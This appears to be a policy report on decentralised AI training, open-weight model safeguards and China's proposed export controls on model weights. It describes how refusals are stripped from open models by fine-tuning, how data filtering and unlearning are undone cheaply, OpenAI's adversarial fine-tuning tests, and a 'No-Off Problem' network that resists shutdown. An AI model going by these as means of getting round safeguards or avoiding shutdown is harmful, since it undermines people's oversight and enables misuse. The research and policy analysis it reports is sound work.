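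Pluralis came closer to the popular idea of strangers pooling their own machines. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, it trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens using 330 outside machines, about 60 at a time. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis allowed only consumer and workstation graphics cards and one modest data-centre model. Even so, the median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, far more than a home computer has, so many of the contributors were probably using professional or rented servers.

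The run got 63 per cent as much training from each unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have. Its training error stayed close to that of a centralised run with the same compressed design, which stopped after 27,000 steps, less than halfway through. The comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but because both runs used compression, it does not measure how much the compression harmed training.

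The evidence for other projects that sound similar is weaker. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a model with 107 billion parameters that it trained with China Mobile in July 2025. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights and test results, which would make the claim easier to check. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of a run's size unless one knows how many tokens the model was trained on.

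Marin is an open project that began at Stanford University, but it does not pool strangers' computers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on computing power donated by a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Anyone can follow the code, experiments and training logs as the work proceeds. The run uses eleven racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips and should take about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is over five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

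| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who supplied the computers | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 approved groups of chips | 6×10²² |
| Consilience, first version | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved participants | about 2.9×10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | anyone with eight B200s, 20 at a time | 4.8×10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Pluralis and about 60 outside machines at a time | 3.1×10²² |
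| Marin 535B (not pooled) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18.75 trillion | one donor | 2.7×10²⁴ |

The figure for Consilience comes from multiplying six by its parameters and tokens.

### How far behind these runs are

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest Chinese base models have used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, some forty times as much as Covenant-72B.

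The largest training runs over the internet use less compute than the largest runs of any kind, but the gap has been closing. The compute of the largest internet runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while that of the largest runs of any kind grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

More recent runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B appeared fifteen months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times the compute, which is growth of about fivefold a year. At 20-fold a year, it would have used about forty times as much. Two runs are too few to overturn a five-year trend, but at the slower rate the gap would not close.

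Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main limit, because developers have yet to combine all the known ways of reducing the data they send. Assembling enough chips is harder. Epoch first compares the task with Folding@home, whose volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers. At its peak, Folding@home could have performed about 2×10²⁵ operations in 100 days, as many as the largest Chinese training runs need. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so this count overstates what the volunteers' machines could have done for AI.

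The second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose users earn money by running specialised computers. The result depends heavily on the measure chosen. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) compares electricity use. Bitcoin used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use. Long, who works at Pluralis, concludes that a network that pays its members could assemble far more computing power than any company.

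Epoch AI values Bitcoin's machines and sites at about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt. Money is a better basis for comparison than power because Bitcoin machines cannot train models, and contributors would have to buy AI chips, which cost much more per watt. A gigawatt would still be enough for a training run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP. But no AI network has shown that it can pay contributors on that scale as reliably as Bitcoin does.

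Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but probably will not catch up this decade. The richest companies have little reason to help, since they can afford data centres, which are more efficient. When one of them runs out of electricity at a site, it can connect several sites of its own. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each site would draw at least 300 megawatts.

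For now, anyone can download a model far better than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues point out that training from scratch over the internet would matter more if the leading developers stopped publishing weights. Until then, pooled computers may be more useful for improving a published model, as Prime Intellect tried to do with INTELLECT-2.

### Would governments lose sight of large runs?

Governments may want to detect large training runs or shut a model down, and Kryś and colleagues argue that the new methods make both harder. Runs are harder to detect because a cloud company that hosts a small part of one may not know what the whole is, whereas a single huge cluster is easy to notice and its owner is easy to identify.

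Training over the internet does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so export controls on hardware still limit what these developers can do. The largest companies can also adopt any method that works for a volunteer network, and they will have more chips to run it on.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, are less worried that distributed training will go undetected. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even across many sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already collect data on how customers use their machines. The article adds that even a divided run would need large sites and new fibre connections, both hard to hide.

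The argument about ownership is stronger than the one about fibre. Covenant-72B was trained over connections with download speeds of 500 megabits a second and upload speeds of 110, which many businesses can buy. No one has trained a leading model over connections like these, so the argument about fibre may still apply to the largest training runs. Transformer also notes that reinforcement learning needs less communication and could make training easier to distribute.

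Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes that many small sites could together exceed the compute thresholds in current and proposed rules, but expects chip tracking and whistleblower protection to remain effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training methods keep scaling.

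Part of this disagreement is about which runs matter. Heim and Pilz discuss the very largest models, which only a few companies can afford. Some legal thresholds are well below that level, so a rule could cover a run much smaller than the leading ones. Rahman's conclusions also depend on a simulation that goes far beyond published experiments, most of which used small models and at most 16 copies. Covenant-72B has confirmed some of the simulation's assumptions, but with at most a hundredth of the compute in the largest simulated cases.

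### A model with no off switch

Published weights are hard to recall, but a government can at least order the companies that host a very large open-weight model to stop. Kryś and colleagues fear a network that would be harder to shut down, in which thousands of people each run a small part of the model and no one is responsible for the whole.

Long proposes Protocol Learning, in which contributors would train a model together and receive shares in it according to the computing power they supplied. The weights would stay divided among them so that nobody could take out a complete copy, and people would pay to use the model through the network. The model would keep working as long as enough members stayed online to hold all the parts. To stop it, nearly everyone would have to leave at about the same time, but new members could replace those who left, and fewer would want to leave as the model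 earned more money. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of Protocol Learning.

Long nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would make advanced AI safer overall. The training data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden flaws. Members would share control instead of leaving it to a few companies, and would have less reason to race one another. Nobody could extract the weights, so nobody could remove the model's safeguards in private, as people do with open-weight models.

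This last advantage and the shutdown problem have the same cause, because a member who can't take the model away and change it can't withdraw it either. Safety then depends on how the members vote on a model that earns them money. Long does not show that they would be more cautious than a company's shareholders. Publishing the data and methods would help outside researchers, but a developer can do that and still be able to switch the model off, as Marin does.

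Long also considers how outsiders might stop a dangerous run. They could join it and deliberately submit bad updates, but this would be very expensive and would fail if the network became good at checking its members' work. Networks need such checks to keep out saboteurs and people who claim rewards for work they have not done, and improving the checks also makes it harder for outsiders to intervene.

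### What stayed central in practice

Existing networks have off switches. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training without a central coordinator, and found in 2025 that no project had fully achieved it. Neither of the two main runs of 2026 achieved it, and both depended on their founders, in different ways.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized". Pluralis ran all the machines for the first and last of the model's seven stages, and four machines in each of the other five. Every piece of text had to pass through the company's machines in the first and last stages, much as messages between the two sides of the seven-person network had to pass through D. During the run's fastest period, those two stages had 30 per cent of the total computing power. If the company's other machines were equally fast, Pluralis supplied more than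 half of the total.

Pluralis also decided who could take part. A single program, the Authorizer, checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it to a stage and issued a temporary credential. The company could remove a participant by refusing to renew the credential. Only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join ever got in, mostly because the run was full.

Each outsider mattered much less. When a large group of them left at the same time, around step 40,000, the training error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. If Pluralis had turned off its own machines, the run would have stopped immediately.

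Pluralis could put the whole model together, because it had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of every stage. The paper presents the system as one in which no single party ever holds the complete weights, but this was true only of the outside contributors, whose machines each held one stage.

In Covenant-72B, a program called the validator tested the participants' updates on small samples of data and chose up to 20 to include in each round. Participants sent their updates through storage at one company, Cloudflare. The developers chose the data, and they changed the training schedule when fewer people took part than expected. After the main run, they fine-tuned the model separately.

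Covenant-72B would have been harder to stop permanently than Pluralis-8B. A government could have ended the organised run by shutting down the validator, but each participant would still have had a full copy of the model. Someone else could then have continued the training with a new coordinator and enough willing participants.

Those participants would probably have wanted to be paid. Covenant-72B rewarded them through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, which gave Bittensor's leaders some power over the project. Covenant AI left the network after the run. According to BTC-Echo's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more control than the network's public image suggested. Covenant AI said it had lost payments and moderation rights. BTC-Echo found no independent confirmation, but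 the price of Bittensor's currency fell by about 18 per cent.

The start-ups need investors too. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million in venture capital across six of them by 2025, including $50 million for Nous Research and $20 million for Prime Intellect. A company that has raised money has named directors and a bank account, so a government can contact it and enforce the law against it. The government can therefore influence a training run even if it can't find most of the participants.

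That influence may not last. Pluralis has published its software, so another group could use it without the company's involvement. Pluralis also says it wants a system that needs no central organiser. A successor would still have to recruit contributors and find a way to pay them, which has been difficult even for start-ups with investors.

The founders also decide what happens to the finished model. Covenant AI published the weights of Covenant-72B, including copies saved earlier in training, under the Apache licence, so people can use the model without the network that trained it.

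## Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

A developer chooses a base model's training data and safeguards before anyone else has the weights, whether it trains the model in one building or over the internet. If those choices lasted through every later copy and change, a few developers could determine much of the safety of open-weight AI for everyone downstream. Some choices last much longer than others. People can remove a model's refusals in minutes, but teaching the model something its developer left out of training takes suitable data and some expertise.

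### Why refusals come off so easily

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text, some of it about toxins, viruses and breaking into computers. The developer then trains it on a far smaller set of examples to refuse dangerous requests. This later training changes when the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it, so someone who can alter the weights can make the model answer those requests again.

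In May 2026 the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The maker of one tool for removing safeguards said that people had used it to produce more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one.

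Google told the Financial Times that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta checks what its models can do before releasing them. Both approaches depend on the developer judging correctly, before release, that the model would be safe enough without its refusals.

Researchers have also tried "unlearning", training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but this has mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts in *Deep Ignorance* and found that at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning could consistently undo them.

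### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They measured "proxy" knowledge, using harmless biology questions rather than real weapons instructions. Specialists had written these questions because people who can answer them are likely to know more dangerous things too.

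The filter had two steps. First, a language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on the proxy topics, and software searched the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent, were let through. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, then judged the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in the final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage of training and removed about 5 per cent of the documents there. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

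The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data for comparison. Each run took about 2.3×10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the largest Chinese runs.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. A model could score 46 per cent on the original set of questions by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, but did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

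The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

Filtering did not help when someone supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each, and the models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. Adding "circuit breaking", training that scrambles a model's handling of harmful material, made the models worse at using the passages. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

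O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little, because someone with a search engine could find the same passages without it. This argument is reasonable for a small model that copies an answer from a page. It is less reassuring for a model that can gather scattered facts and plan with them, which models of this size could not do well enough to test.

### How much is 300 million tokens?

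Fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2×10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly nine hours on one H100. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of undoing the Deep Ignorance filter at less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. If a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters needed the same number of tokens, the computation would take only about 130 H100-hours, or about $500 at $4 an hour, though the memory needed for such a large model would raise the cost.

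Computing power is therefore a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues are more hopeful that the difficulty of obtaining data will be a barrier. The proxy documents and questions they used cost their makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, because only experts can write or recognise it. Nobody knows how good such a collection has to be for fine-tuning to work.

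The barrier also has to stop the most capable person or group willing to share the result. If one well-funded group restores the missing knowledge and uploads the model, everyone else can download it without collecting any data. A filter that deters 999 people out of 1,000 could therefore still fail. It would do better against a group that keeps its work secret, as someone planning an attack might.

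### Newer experiments, mostly on small models

Several groups tested data filtering again in 2026. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a biology article could stay in the data without its medical passages. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, training on unfiltered data took only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

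A common worry about filtering, which Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago described to the Financial Times, is that models without dangerous material in their training data could be "naive" and fail to notice malicious use. But Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. The worry has more support when filtering targets behaviour rather than facts. O'Brien and colleagues describe two studies in which filtering out toxic text left models easier to manipulate in some ways. They suggest that a model can work out how to be rude from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents.

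Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the filtered text. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model had to train on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
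|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging, but the amounts of fine-tuning are tiny. Fine-tuning the largest of these models on 2.09 million tokens would take an H100 about half a minute. The measure is also easy for the attacker to meet. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after several times as much fine-tuning. Suppression also somewhat weakened the model's ability in biology, the nearest subject, though much less than in medicine.

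Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Viral protein sequences may be easy to get, so access to the removed data looks less likely to be an obstacle here than it does for expert text.

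The explanation for the Deep Ignorance results is also disputed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the released models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear, so they doubt that the missing information explains that advantage. Their runs were much shorter than the original ones, and they limit their conclusion to the conditions they tested. Even so, a developer should not treat filtered data as proof that a model will be slow to relearn.

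All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and filtering could work better or worse in larger models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened with size in several studies, but Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from each document, so a few documents that get past the filter could matter more. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

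### OpenAI plays the attacker

A developer that expects its safeguards to fail can test what a determined attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss with OpenAI's best methods, first to stop refusing requests and then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

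Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's closed model o3 was below this threshold, and the team used a version of it that did not refuse requests as a comparison. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It generally beat the other open models, though often only slightly. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found it in further tests to be about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. In cybersecurity it did no better than o3 on any test, and no model completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. Extra cybersecurity training made little difference,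 because the model mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own methods had not reached it. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

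The first answer was stronger evidence than an ordinary safety test, since few attackers could have trained the model better than OpenAI did. But the company was judging its own product, and it had to decide once for the whole life of the weights, even though attackers may later have better methods and tools. Wallace and colleagues also did not try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so could have raised the scores further.

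The second answer has a different weakness, which is that small increases in capability add up if every developer reasons the same way. If each new model is 5 per cent more capable than the best one already available, no single release changes much, but ten in a row raise the level by 63 per cent. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. In the case of gpt-oss, the team fine-tuned only that model, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get from other open models and overstated the risk gpt-oss added. This supports OpenAI's decision.

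OpenAI had filtered its data too, apparently with little effect. It had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had seen the full amount. This is consistent with Deep Ignorance, because a model that sees half of a large collection can still learn most of what is in it. But a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is worth little without details of what it removed and how it checked the result. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit these details.

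### Deciding how much to release

Tests like OpenAI's have since become a common recommendation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assessing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, consider such testing necessary before release.

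Their framework, published in November, sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a "green" model in full, because the risk stays acceptable even if people strip its safeguards. It should temporarily withhold the weights of a "yellow" model or give them only to approved users, and suspend the release of a "red" one. Developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, so an ability that would be acceptable behind an API may be too dangerous to publish.

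Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 followed the yellow pattern. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to change its plans and gives defenders a head start.

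Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend placing a model in a zone through an overall judgement of its abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could cope. They give no formula for this judgement and accept that different developers may reach different conclusions about the same model. So a company that wants to publish a model can probably justify placing it in the green zone, and nobody outside the company can overrule that decision.

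A developer can do little once it has published a model's weights. It can study how people abuse comparable closed models through their APIs, since they may misuse downloaded models in similar ways. It can also scan public sites for altered versions and share incident reports with other developers. A hidden mark in the weights can help it trace copies, though a skilled user may be able to remove the mark. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosts, repositories and the rest of society to limit the damage. It can still use what it learns from monitoring to make a better decision about the next model.

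### Derivatives inherit flaws but not fixes

Everyone who builds on an open-weight model starts from a copy of its weights as they were when downloaded. The copy includes the model's knowledge, its gaps and any flaw the original developer missed. If the original developer later corrects the weights, a derivative gets the correction only if the derivative's developer repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected weights.

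Copying can also spread a good safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a user with no interest in biological weapons might. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models performed as poorly on the proxy topics as before. A hobbyist who adapts a filtered model to write poetry therefore passes on the safeguard without knowing it is there, though the same changes might well weaken trained refusals.

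But Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it could mean training the model again from scratch.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) study how flaws spread, using data on 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by a security database. Most of the flaws they discuss are in a model's files rather than its answers. For example, loading a model stored in some older file formats can run hidden code on the user's computer.

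Of the flagged models, 136 had served as the base for 419 derivatives, and the database had also flagged 43 of these derivatives. That is about 10 per cent, compared with roughly 1 per cent of all the model collections the database had scanned, so models with a flagged parent seem more likely to be flagged themselves. The true figure may be higher, because the scanner had not checked many of the derivatives. But inheritance was not the main source of flaws, since only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models with a recorded parent had a parent that was also flagged.

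The best evidence on whether derivative models adopt fixes comes from one model family. A flagged model that classifies text as positive or negative, with over 655,000 downloads, had 24 derivatives. Only four of them used an available safer file format, although converting a model to it requires no further training. The sample is small, and some of the developers may never have seen the warning. But if so few adopt an easy fix, a correction that requires new training will probably reach even fewer.

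People who only use the models were not much more careful. Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models in the code of 5,040 public software projects. The common patterns of use they extracted from that code showed no sign that developers had checked where a model came from or made it safe to load.

Hugging Face shows these security warnings on the flagged model's page. Someone who downloads a model built from one of its derivatives has no reason to visit that page, just as the user of a relabelled Gemma derivative has no reason to look up Google's original terms. A repository could automatically copy warnings to all models derived from a flagged one, at least where uploaders have recorded the parent model. This would not fix the models, but more people would know that they needed to act.

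### One careless developer

If all but one of the leading developers filter their training data well, a determined attacker can still get the missing knowledge by downloading the last developer's model, so the others' filtering achieves little against that attacker. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its second question about gpt-oss, since a release adds little risk if people can already get something as capable elsewhere.

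The usual reply is that very few developers can make a leading model. Persuading or compelling half a dozen companies is realistic, whereas policing everyone who fine-tunes is not. New derivatives are also concentrated in a few model families, so a filter in the most popular family would reach a large share of new derivatives.

A small number still leaves room for failure. If six developers can each be relied on to filter properly nine times out of ten, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one fails in a given generation of models is

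1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 per cent

At 99 per cent reliability, the chance of at least one failure among six developers falls to about 6 per cent. With sixty developers, it would be 45 per cent. Having few developers therefore helps a lot, but only if nearly all of them take the work seriously.

Developers have mixed incentives to filter their training data. Filtering adds almost no computation, but a filter that removes 8 per cent of the documents will remove some useful science along with the dangerous science. A company that sells to drug makers may not want a model that is weak in virology. If its rivals' models are stronger there, customers can switch as easily as they switched from Llama to Qwen.

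A careless developer does less damage if its models lag behind the leaders'. When the only unfiltered model is a year older than the best filtered ones, an attacker has to use a weaker model or work to restore what filtering removed from a stronger one. Filtering by the leaders then gives others about a year to prepare. It also reduces harm from people who would misuse whatever model they already had but would not look for another.

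The leading developers would probably need outside pressure to keep filtering if it lost them customers. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which makes that pressure easier to apply, because a single government could in principle set the rules for most of these developers.

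## China's export licences for model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring export licences for the weights of the country's leading AI models. Their proposal, Announcement 48, counts publication as export, so Moonshot AI would need a licence before putting its next large model on Hugging Face. The ministries promise to grant most such licences automatically.

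The ministries took comments until 15 November and had published no final text by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the final scope will depend on the comments. But the announcement's requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies took effect at once.

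### The export catalogue

Chinese law sorts technology exports into three classes. A company can export "free" technology after filing its contract with the authorities, needs a licence for "restricted" technology, and cannot export "prohibited" technology. A government catalogue lists everything restricted or prohibited.

The Commerce Ministry has revised this catalogue repeatedly since 2001. According to ChinaTalk, recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where other countries depend on Chinese production. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business.

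Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted. The prohibited list includes AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets specified thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The restricted list includes tools for finding software vulnerabilities, designs for advanced chips, and the core technology of the most powerful models.

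Training data can also bring a model under the rule. The ministries would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for its most sensitive information, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", a broader category. Both controls would apply even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a model is exempt from the "important data" restriction if such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer meets several safety conditions, or if the data are lawfully public. An exempt model may still need a licence because of its size or performance.

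### Three ways to qualify as a leading model

The licence requirement covers a leading model's weights, important copies saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for training or running it efficiently. A model counts as leading if it meets any one of three tests.

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁶ FLOP or more | None known |
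| Size | 2 trillion parameters or more | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Ranking | Global top ten at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's law SB 53. It is about five times the compute of the largest Chinese training runs. Most leading Chinese models are also mixtures of experts, which need less computation for their size. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. A model that used all of its two trillion parameters for every token would reach the threshold after about 8 trillion tokens.

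The size test catches large mixtures of experts that the compute test misses. It is also easy to apply, since anyone with the weights can count the parameters, whereas outsiders usually have to estimate compute. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and ChinaTalk warns that they could stay just below two trillion. The delivery company Meituan already publishes a capable model below that size, LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026).

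Developers that kept their models under the size limit would give up more as rival models grew. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Zhipu to pass two trillion parameters. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). A developer could also keep a model that exceeds the limit private and publish a smaller model, distilled from it, that stays under the limit.

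A strong small model could still meet the ranking test. The draft accepts rankings by leading Chinese or foreign testing organisations and large industry platforms, without naming any. The rankings may cover overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, among other things. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out in November, ranked sixth on the coding leaderboard Code Arena, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). It could need a licence even if it were half its size.

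Under such a broad test, even a modest model could need a licence because it was cheap and widely used, or because it was among the ten safest. A model might also need a licence in March but not in September, if newer models had pushed it out of every top ten and it met neither of the other tests.

Moonshot offers a new model through its API before it publishes the weights, so testers have time to rank it. A developer that published the weights on launch day might have no ranking to report.

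### Six ways to take a model abroad

Whether a developer needs a licence also depends on how foreigners will use the model, according to a Commerce Ministry statement reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
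|---|---|
| The weights are already public | No licence |
| They use an API, app, website or online software | No licence |
| A lightweight version runs on their own device | No licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| The developer delivers unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

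The ministry would not restrict online services, probably because API customers never receive the weights. A foreign company could still use a Chinese model's answers to distil it, much as Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of distilling theirs.

The ministry describes automatic licensing as "即报即出", roughly "export as soon as you report". For most open-weight releases, applying for a licence would therefore be more like notifying the government than asking for permission. But developers would have to apply before publishing, and the ministry could later narrow the list of cases that qualify for automatic licensing.

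Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists automatic licences, the easier procedure, only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. If a general-purpose model were good enough at writing malware to fall under the prohibition, its developer could not get an automatic licence, even if it wanted to release the weights openly.

Once a developer has published a model, the exemption for public technology applies, so exporting the model no longer requires a licence that the government could refuse. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rule takes effect.

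### What companies must do already

Since 16 October, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, authorises its use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner's control. The ministry can require registration in other cases, and exports already under way must also be registered. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists what the exporter must declare, including the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value.

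Companies decide for themselves whether they must register, and registration is not a licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced a registration system alongside a draft, and thinks the government wants better data before it settles the final rule. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights.

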